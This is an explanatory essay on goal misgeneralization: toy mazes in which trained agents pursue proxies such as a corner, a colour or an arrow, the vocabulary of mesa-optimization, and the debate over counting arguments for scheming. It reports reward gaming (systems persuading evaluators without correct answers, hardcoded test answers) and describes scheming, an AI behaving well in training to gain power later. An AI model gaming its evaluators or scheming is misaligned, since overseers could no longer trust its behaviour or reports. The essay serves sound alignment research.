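# Keys, chests and mazes: toy examples of learned objectives that differ from the training reward

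## What it means for a trained agent to learn the wrong objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a function written by the designers assigns a numerical reward to what happens. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more common. An agent can finish training with an excellent score and then, in an unfamiliar environment, competently pursue something the designers never rewarded.

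In 2019 several researchers used small imagined worlds to explain how a trained agent could learn the wrong objective. Some were mazes whose exits are marked by a colour or an arrow, and another was a grid with few keys and many treasure chests. Researchers have since built several of these worlds and trained agents in them. The worlds are simple, but saying what an agent has learned in one of them, and whether "goal" is the right word for it, depends on a few definitions.

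### How reward shapes an agent

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In these toy experiments, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run through the task. It begins from a starting position and ends when the agent reaches a final state, such as the exit of a maze, or when time runs out.

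Training aims at a high total of reward, with later reward counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula for this total, the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and to 0.84 if it takes 17. A short detour therefore lowers the discounted reward so little that a policy that often takes small detours can still score well.

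An agent trained on only one maze could memorise the moves, so designers use software to generate many levels and train the agent on all of them. A level is one layout of walls, objects and starting position. If the test levels differ in kind from the training levels, for example because the exits have changed colour, researchers call this a distribution shift.

Most of the experiments on these worlds use policy-gradient methods, which let the current policy act, record which actions came before more reward than usual, and change the weights to make those actions more likely in similar situations. The reward function stays in the training code and affects the network only through many small corrections to its behaviour. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and the training algorithm itself contains no concept of an exit.

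*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), disputes the common argument that training must yield agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The essay covers only policy-gradient training without a built-in planner, and in 2025 Turner added that a language model, already trained on a lot of text about reward, might well start out with thoughts about it. That qualification hardly applies to a small network that starts from random weights and is trained only on mazes.

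When several objectives would earn the same reward in training, the reward doesn't determine which one the policy ends up fitting. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger attributed the outcome mainly to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network design and a training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. We can't tell which objective the policy fits by watching it on the training levels, because all the candidates lead to the same behaviour there.

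### What a system is optimized to do, and what it optimizes for

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap. The cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would do that, but it has no goal because it doesn't search for anything itself.

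"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns how a system works internally, so a bottle cap's reliability at keeping water in a bottle is no evidence that the cap is an optimizer.

In machine learning, the training algorithm plays the designer's part by searching through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which for the agents in these toy worlds is the training reward. The resulting network is usually more like the bottle cap, a product of optimization that does no optimizing itself. But it could also be a planner that predicts where different routes lead and picks the one that scores best by some internal standard. Such a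 network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"), and its internal standard is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a smaller agent inside it.

The mesa-objective is whatever standard the training algorithm found that produced good scores, rather than one a programmer specified. Once training ends, the reward function no longer affects what the agent does, and a mesa-optimizer acts on its mesa-objective alone. It is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the reward function on the training data but not in every situation it might later meet, and robustly aligned if they agree everywhere.

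Evolution is the usual example. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced brains that plan towards other goals, so some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and say that it will not hold up under close scrutiny.

The behavioral objective, by contrast, is the one an observer would infer from what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function that would explain the system's behavior. Anything has a behavioral objective in this sense. For a bottle cap it could be "score 1 for doing exactly what this bottle cap does, and 0 otherwise", which fits perfectly but is useless. An inferred objective is useful when it is much simpler than a list of the system's actions and still predicts what the system will do somewhere new.

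Hubinger and colleagues expected internal search to go with coherent, predictable aims of this kind, but said in a note that they did not know whether search was necessary or sufficient for them. That question later became a subject of dispute.

### Competent failure and plain failure

Later experimenters mostly defined the problem by the agent's behaviour rather than its internal workings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. If the agent stops doing anything sensible, they call it a capability failure. They state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

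One agent can show both kinds of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a harmless capability failure.

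Another test left the agent's view unaltered but replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully around obstacles and kept following the new partner despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Following the bad partner earned far less because the agent used its navigation skill to reach the wrong places.

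The two teams' definitions differ slightly. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training would make it perform that task well. Suppose a maze agent heads smoothly for its old destination but would need long retraining to find its way to the new one. Langosco and colleagues could count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Under both definitions, a consistent pattern of behaviour is enough, and the network need not represent a goal internally.

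The distinction also affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper, considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world should reduce capability failures. But if the model of reward is skewed, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong objective.

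### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned objective

Goal misgeneralization is different from a badly written reward, although the agent does something unwanted in both cases. Suppose a designer wants a simulated mouse to find cheese but carelessly rewards it for reaching the top corner of the maze. A mouse that sits in the corner and ignores the cheese earns full reward, because the reward itself is wrong. If the designer instead rewards reaching the cheese, but the cheese is in the top corner of every training maze, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. If it still runs there after the cheese is moved, it earns nothing, because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

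In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell a bad reward from goal misgeneralization, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. A high score points to a bad reward, and a low score points to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect when the reward is bad and merely incomplete in goal misgeneralization. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar distinction. They define outer alignment as the problem of matching the training reward to what the designers want, and inner alignment as the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training reward.

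The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a good example of the outer problem. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The systems did well by the flawed standard they had. TurnTrout stressed in a follow-up essay that exploiting such a standard is different from wanting reward for its own sake, since a program that hardcodes the answers to its tests has found an unintended solution but need not be seeking reward.

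An agent can learn the wrong objective even from perfect feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct, from labels that are never mistaken. It could learn to predict correctness, or to predict what the human engineer would write on the label. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different predictions when the engineer misses a bug.

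With large systems the check can be hard to run, because nobody is sure what the training reward favoured. Shah and colleagues leave open why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have been trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer.

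### Why the worlds are small

That uncertainty mostly disappears in a toy world. The reward fits on one line, and anyone can check what it favours. There are only a few rival objectives, and each corresponds to something visible, such as a corner, a colour or a key. An experimenter can test which one fits an agent's behaviour by moving one object. Langosco and colleagues built one grid so simple that they could list every candidate objective, "reach this square" for each square the agent could enter, and compare them all. They add that the same calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

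Small worlds also permit an exact account of when two objectives come apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from a proxy objective, meaning one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the training reward in most training situations and for very different behaviour in some new ones. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the training reward $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if

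$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the training reward. Training on such a level can never count against pursuing the proxy well. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the training reward, by more than some chosen amount $C$.

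A maze is distinguishing for a proxy objective if training on it would discourage the proxy. For the proxy "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while one with the cheese down a dead end on the far side is distinguishing. Some mazes fall in between. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, some corner-seeking policies will pick it up by luck, so training there penalises only the others. The definition is deliberately one-sided, since it doesn't cover whether pursuing the training reward would do badly by the proxy's standard.

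These toy examples show the failure clearly, but researchers chose the corner, the colour and the key because they expected agents to learn the wrong objective from them. Shah and colleagues concede that they built many of their own examples to display goal misgeneralization, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how often it arises when nobody is trying to produce it.

Two questions apply to all the examples. The first is which objective the agent's behaviour fits, and moving the cheese can go a long way towards answering it. The second is whether the agent has an objective at all. A mouse that runs to the corner may be planning a route there, or it may equally be following a few reflexes, such as "go up where the way is open, otherwise go right", that happen to end there in most mazes. On many levels, both kinds of mouse would take the same path.

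## The red door and the green arrow: two imagined mazes

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated pseudo-alignment with a maze that nobody had built. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red, and the training reward is

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A second objective mentions only colour:

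$$O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every door in training is red, so an agent that reaches a door also reaches something red. The two objectives match only if the reverse is also true, so the training mazes can contain nothing red except the doors. Hubinger and colleagues don't state this second condition, but their claim that the objectives are equivalent in training depends on it. When both conditions hold, every episode scores either 1 on both formulas or 0 on both. An agent that finds the door in 950 of 1,000 training mazes therefore averages 0.95 on both.

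A policy-gradient method learns about the objective only from these numbers. If someone replaced $O_{\text{base}}$ with $O_{\text{alt}}$ in the training code and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers, training would produce exactly the same weights. Training on more mazes of the same kind wouldn't change this, because none of them is a distinguishing level for the colour objective.

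### The cells that training leaves empty

Sorting objects by the two properties shows what the agent never meets in training.

| | Red | Not red |
|---|---|---|
| Door | In every training maze. Both objectives give 1. | Never in training. $O_{\text{base}}$ gives 1, $O_{\text{alt}}$ gives 0. |
| Not a door | Never in training. $O_{\text{base}}$ gives 0, $O_{\text{alt}}$ gives 1. | Walls and floor, in every training maze. Both objectives give 0. |

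Hubinger and colleagues imagine testing the trained agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The agent might reliably navigate to the blue door, which they count as robust alignment, or to red objects, which they count as pseudo-alignment. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

The test is better with both blue doors and red objects than with only one of these changes, because an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would then head for different places in every maze. If the experimenters only repainted the doors, an agent that seeks red things would have no target. It might wander, and an observer could easily conclude that it had lost the ability to navigate. If they kept the doors red and added red objects, the same agent would often still go to a door because it was closer.

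Even this test may not reveal which objective the agent learned. Each of the two empty cells can hold a 0 or a 1, so four objectives of this simple kind fit the training mazes perfectly. Besides "reach a door" and "reach something red", they are "reach a red door", with a 0 in both cells, and "reach anything that is red or a door", with a 1 in both. An agent with the "red door" objective would have no target in the test maze, and its behaviour might look like the plain failure in the footnote. An agent with the "red or a door" objective would go to whichever object was nearer, so an observer who saw only a few mazes could mistake it for a door-seeker or a red-seeker.

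### A green arrow at the end of the maze

Evan Hubinger described the other maze in a blog post that called on researchers to demonstrate this kind of failure in a real trained agent. Langosco and colleagues cite the post as from 2020, but it was published on 23 September 2019, three months after the red door maze. The date appears in the list of links below a slightly earlier post by Hubinger, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019).

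In this example an agent learns to get to the end of small mazes, and a green arrow marks the end of each one. The test maze is larger, and the arrow is somewhere other than the end. Hubinger listed three possible outcomes:

1. The agent can only solve small mazes and gets lost in the large one.
2. The agent navigates the large maze and gets to the end, as intended.
3. The agent navigates the large maze just as well, but to the green arrow.

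He found the third outcome the most concerning, because the agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. He summarized an inner alignment failure as a case where the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. He also thought an agent would need some internal search to fail this way, which others disputed.

The test changes two things at once. Moving the arrow separates the two candidate objectives, and enlarging the maze checks that the agent has learned to navigate, since routes memorised from small mazes won't be enough. The larger maze also makes the first outcome more likely. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, replied that if only the arrow moved, he expected the agent to keep its navigation skill, whichever destination it chose. If the maze also grew, he thought complete failure more likely than not, though he said this depended on how the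 designers encoded the maze for the network.

### Why an agent might prefer the arrow

Hubinger guessed that models favour proxies that are easier for them to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of their input data. He called these hypotheses and wanted experiments to test them. The green arrow fits the guess well, because a network that receives an image of the maze can pick out the arrow from a small patch of pixels, whereas finding the end without a marker may require it to work out something about the layout. The guess is harder to apply to the red doors, since a door might be as easy to recognise by its shape as by its colour.

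Hubinger and colleagues had already given some reasons to expect simple proxies. An agent that pursues the training reward directly may have to work out, during each episode, which nearer aims serve it. Training can save the agent this work by making those aims its objectives. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

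They also suggest that an agent might pursue proxies at first and come to track the real reward later. Training improves a network by small steps, and a network that models how its actions affect the proxy needs fewer parts than one that also models how the proxy affects the reward. But something has to drive the later change, and in the red door mazes, switching from seeking redness to seeking doors would never earn extra reward. An agent that started out seeking red things could therefore keep doing so throughout training.

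Langosco and colleagues also expect proxies to be simpler, and add that they may be denser, meaning that they give the agent something to aim at more often than the true reward does. Density makes no difference in either of these mazes, because the agent reaches the door and the red thing at the same moment, once per episode, as it does the arrow and the end of the maze.

### The worry that the demonstration is trivial

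Hubinger raised an objection to his own proposal. If an experimenter deliberately builds an environment in which a second reward always matches the training reward, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the second. Both imagined mazes are open to this objection. The red door example even includes both reward formulas and the stipulation that they agree.

He didn't think the objection was fatal, because he thought that observation was a good part of the problem. He wanted an environment natural enough to show that the trouble isn't confined to artificial cases, but he also wanted its likely proxies to be obvious, so that an experimenter could build a test for each. These aims conflict because natural environments contain many quantities that rise and fall with the reward, and the more there are, the harder it is to tell which one the agent has learned. Hubinger wrote in a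 note that this is the real worry about very capable systems, since their environments may contain too many proxies for anyone to test them all.

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* had suggested a way to use even a contrived environment to study which objective an agent learns and under what conditions. The experimenter trains an agent where several simple, obvious objectives explain the reward equally well, then tests it where those objectives would lead to different behavior. The experimenter then varies the network's size or inductive biases and checks whether the agent learns a different proxy.

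### The arrow or the exit?

One reader of Hubinger's post liked the maze example but, on seeing the large maze, was unsure what the agent was supposed to do. The task might be to find the green arrow, with the exit being only where the arrow usually is. Or it might be to leave the maze, with the arrow as a proxy. Hubinger does say that the agent's task is to get to the end, which settles the question, but the reader had seen the same pictures as the imagined agent and found both answers reasonable.

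The confusion matters because nothing in the training mazes can resolve it. The arrow is always at the end of the maze, so the agent gets the same reward whether the code checks for the end or for the arrow. If two teams trained on identical mazes, one with a reward for reaching the end and the other with a reward for reaching the arrow, they would get identical networks. If those networks then followed the arrow in the large maze, the result would be goal misgeneralization for the first team and a success for the second.

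So an objective is "wrong" only relative to the designers' reward function, and nobody could discover that it is wrong by studying the network alone. The arrow-following agent also hasn't made a mistake in reasoning from its experience. A person given the same experience and no further explanation could only guess what the designers wanted. The designers can fix the problem by giving the agent more information, which for an agent trained only by reward means including mazes where the arrow and the end are in different places.

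Langosco and colleagues connect this to an older problem in inverse reinforcement learning, and borrow a distinction between two reasons why an observer may fail to recover the right reward function from behaviour. The first is that some reward functions rank all policies the same way. For example, a reward of 10 for each door is equivalent to a reward of 1, so no maze could separate the two, and there is no need to. The second is that some reward functions, such as the one for doors and the one for red things, call for different behaviour in some mazes, but the observer has seen only mazes where they agree. Goal misgeneralization can arise in this second case, when the agent doesn't encounter a maze that separates the reward functions until after training.

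### A button, a lamp and ten seconds

The general problem is called unidentifiability, meaning that the training data don't contain enough information to pick out one objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe another difficulty that remains even when the data do contain enough. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is on. One possible agent tries to maximize button presses, and another tries to maximize lamp light. Both press the button as often as possible, so they behave identically and earn the same reward.

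Anyone who studied a recording of the training could tell that the designers were rewarding the lamp and not the button press, because the reward comes when the lamp lights up, ten seconds after the press. The red door mazes offer no such clue. But the clue in the lamp example doesn't affect what the agent learns, because training selects a network by what it does, and the two agents do the same thing. The button-presser therefore loses no reward by having the wrong objective.

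A different kind of training could make use of the delay. Hubinger and colleagues discuss systems that learn to predict the reward and pass the prediction to a built-in planner. If such a system predicted reward at the moment of the press, it would be wrong by ten seconds every time, and training would correct it even though the error never led to a bad action. The same method fails on the red doors, because a system that predicts reward at red things makes no errors for training to correct. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a learned model of the reward remains underdetermined outside the training data.

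### From many candidates to a probable mistake

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, because of unidentifiability, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. In their view, each objective that training can't distinguish from the reward is another way to be pseudo-aligned, and there are far fewer ways to be robustly aligned. Shah expressed a similar view about behavioral objectives in his reply to the green arrow post. He thought there were so many potential ones that ordinary training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, so he was less interested than Hubinger in finding out which.

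In the red door maze, the number of objectives that fit training grows quickly with the number of properties. Two properties, door and red, make four kinds of object. Only two kinds appear in training, so each of the other two could be a goal or not, and $2^2 = 4$ objectives fit. Now suppose that the door is also always in the top right corner and that nothing else ever is. Three properties make eight kinds of object, still only two appear in training, and $2^6 = 64$ objectives fit. Only one of the 64 is "reach a door". A fourth property, such as a handle that every door has and nothing else has, raises the total to $2^{14} = 16{,}384$.

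Most of these objectives are wrong, but concluding that the agent will probably learn a wrong one requires an assumption about which objectives training tends to produce. If training picked an objective uniformly at random, the chance of getting the right one would be 1 in 64. But training has inductive biases, so it may reach some of the 64 easily and others hardly ever. Langosco and colleagues were more careful. They treat the existence of a proxy that matches the reward in training as necessary for goal misgeneralization but "by no means sufficient", and they expect the outcome to depend mostly on those biases.

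### Belrose and Pope against counting

The best-known attack on this style of inference is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The essay responds to a more alarming argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had analysed in a report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. According to that argument, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and only rather specific goals would lead it to behave well honestly, so we should expect training to produce schemers. Like the inference about doors, this one goes from the number of candidates to the probability of getting one.

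Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the questions while getting the 992 examples right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

Almost all of these ways get nearly every unseen question wrong, yet the network in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite did generalize to unseen questions. If the number of candidates determined what a network learns, no network would ever learn to add.

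Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that real networks can reach the bad solutions, which a defender might doubt. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53 per cent on a two-way test where guessing gives 50. Their weights were similar to those of the good networks, yet ordinary training avoided these bad solutions and reached 98.5 per cent.

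Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that all outcomes should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them to be fair. Elsewhere its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, gives every event a 50 per cent chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle.

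The door objectives have this defect too. The share of correct objectives fell from 1 in 4 to 1 in 64 and then to 1 in 16,384 only because the number of properties used to describe the maze changed. The maze itself could have stayed the same.

### What the parody leaves standing

The addition example is decisive evidence against the idea that training picks at random from everything that fits. It is weaker evidence that a network will learn the objective its designers intended, because the unseen sums were of the same kind as the training sums. On unseen mazes of the training kind, an agent that seeks red things and an agent that seeks doors both do perfectly. They differ only when a maze contains a blue door or a red object that isn't a door, and the addition experiment had no comparable test. Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that, across many tasks, performance in training predicts performance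 on test sets that look fairly different. But these two agents perform equally well in training, so their training performance can't predict which of them will do well in the test.

Belrose and Pope also argue against the assumption that an agent has one precise inner goal, which training can get right or wrong. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, snapping at dots feeds the frog just as well, so natural selection could never favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at dots. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope take it as a reason to give up the idea that the frog has an exact target. They think evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

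This may be enough for the frog, but it doesn't settle the maze case, because two networks can differ in what they would do with a blue door even if neither has an exact inner target. Belrose and Pope themselves say that goals can't differ unless behaviour differs in some possible situation, and the blue door maze is such a situation. Whether the agent is likely to meet it depends on where the designers use the agent.

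### Counting networks instead of objectives

Several people replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Hubinger objected that a sound argument has to count the algorithms a network could run, and that counting input-output tables, as the parody does, is bound to predict bad generalization. One commenter gave the example of a network that can store a megabyte. If a table of memorised training data fills half the space, the other half can hold anything, so there are about $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ versions of the network. A short general rule takes up almost no space, so there are close to $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ versions that use it. Counted this way, networks that have learned the rule vastly outnumber those that have memorised the examples, and the count correctly predicts that networks can learn to add.

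Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on the essay that an argument from counting and an argument from simplicity are the same argument, because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. This supports the use of counting, but once each objective is weighted by its simplicity, the number of wrong objectives no longer matters much. A reviewer of the essay asked what counting still added to the argument and gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that it is close to 0.6.

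The same reviewer pointed to a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where a coin always lay. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels corrected most of the problem. The agent then mostly followed the simple rule of going to the coin, although a stranger rule could have fitted the altered levels and still missed the coin elsewhere. This suggests that training favours simple rules over others that fit the same levels.

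Byrnes replied that his defence concerns much more capable systems. A system that understands it is in training can give the right answers in pursuit of almost any goal, so almost any goal fits the data. He said that such scheming is far beyond the video-game agents, and agreed that without scheming, counting provides negligible evidence for doom. By his own account, then, his defence gives little reason to expect a maze agent to go wrong.

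Carlsmith defended a vaguer version of the counting argument. Suppose that a man ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even though the numbers don't prove it. Belrose and Pope had already rejected this version too, because people could once have said the same about memorising, and many did. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between these two: counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from the way training really works. It suggests that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs quite readily.

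For small maze agents this middle position seems right, and most of the 64 objectives can be set aside. Few people would expect a network to learn "reach any door, except one that is in the corner and isn't red". The serious candidates are the door, the colour and perhaps the corner, because they are simple. If redness is easy to compute from the input image and a door is a complicated shape, the colour objective is simpler than the right one, and that is enough to cause the failure regardless of the other 62.

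## What agents trained in mazes went for

The first agents trained on these ideas came two years after the imagined mazes, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). Koch, Langosco and colleagues adapted Hubinger's green arrow proposal, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching the end of the maze and the proxy is a visible marker. They instead rewarded the agent for reaching a visible object, a piece of cheese, and made a place the proxy. Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization in a later version of the paper.

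### Cheese in the top right corner

Koch and colleagues started from Maze, one of the games in Procgen, a set of arcade-like games whose levels a program generates. The program builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with every square walled off from its neighbours, then goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two squares not yet connected. The finished maze therefore has exactly one path from the agent to any other square, and many dead ends. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in most of these mazes, so one that reliably reaches the top right corner of a new maze has learned something about finding its way.

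In the ordinary game, the cheese is at a random spot. Koch and colleagues put it in the top right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent on the ordinary game. The agent ignored the cheese and still went to the corner. Only the cheese had moved, and the agent could still navigate the maze. Shah had expected an agent to keep this skill in a test where only the arrow moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the same failure in a 2025 rerun of the experiment.

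For the revised paper, Langosco and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the cheese always being in one spot. They let it appear anywhere in a region at the top right, and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. The agents still used location as a proxy. This is more surprising than the first result, because once the region is larger than one square, running to the corner no longer guarantees the cheese. However, a looser proxy, such as "head for the top right and take the cheese once it is close", would still earn nearly full reward.

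At least one trained policy behaves like a mixture of the two objectives. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a policy that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's old location in others. The researchers found that several distances in the maze helped to predict which it would do. One of these was the distance to the cheese from the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The straight-line distance helped to predict the policy's choice even after they had accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away, so the policy seems to respond to how near the cheese looks. "It learned to go to the corner" is therefore a good first description of such an agent, but too simple.

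### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In the corner maze, the agent followed position rather than an object's appearance. Koch and colleagues suspected that it did so because a position takes simple actions to reach, since the agent can keep heading the same way. To remove that advantage, they built a second maze that placed the rewarded object at random, so the agent could find it only by how it looked. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the yellow star.

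In the revised paper, Langosco and colleagues used different objects. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 runs they included.

This is the closest anyone came to building the red door maze. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which is both yellow and a line, just as the imagined door is both red and a door. The test maze has a yellow gem and a line that isn't yellow. As with the arrow and the exit, whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the designer meant. The training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the test maze doesn't contain one, so going to the gem is an error only if the designer wanted lines and the color was incidental. Koch and colleagues similarly say that going to the star in their maze is undesirable if the agent is supposed to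 collect gems. The corner maze doesn't have this ambiguity, because the cheese is still in the maze and reaching it still earns the reward.

So the line-and-gem test is better evidence of what agents prefer than of whether they fail. Even its evidence for a colour preference turned out to need considerable qualification.

### More than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agent had preferred colour to shape. They began with the original code, which draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. The largest mazes are 25 squares across, so each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture completely erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

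A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to whichever one it can see, and it is equally likely to reach either if it can see both or neither. The gem is visible 80 per cent of the time and the line 50 per cent, so the agent reaches the gem first with probability

$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.65.$$

That is well short of 89 per cent, so vanishing lines probably explain only part of the result. The earlier test also suggests this, since the object that lost there was a gem rather than a line.

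Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a cleaner version. Every maze was 5 by 5, so the shapes stayed visible, and the objects had pure colours. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

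The researchers trained their first 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes. The researchers measured competence by the length of the episode. A trained agent reaches an object in 4 steps on average, while one that moves at random takes 96. They measured preference by counting how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. In a test with an invisible second object, this happened about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference.

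Most of the 100 agents were competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A designer who trained only one agent would have concluded that such agents follow colour or that they follow shape, depending on the seed and the colour of the line in the test.

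The proposed explanation is based on how the agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in red and green and zero in blue, so a network can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a pure red line against a black background. If the maze contains a red line and a yellow gem, the agent goes to the gem because it can detect nothing else, and an observer concludes that it prioritises colour over shape. In a maze with a green line and a yellow gem, both objects are equally bright in the green channel. If the same agent then goes to the line, presumably because the line has the familiar shape, the observer concludes the opposite.

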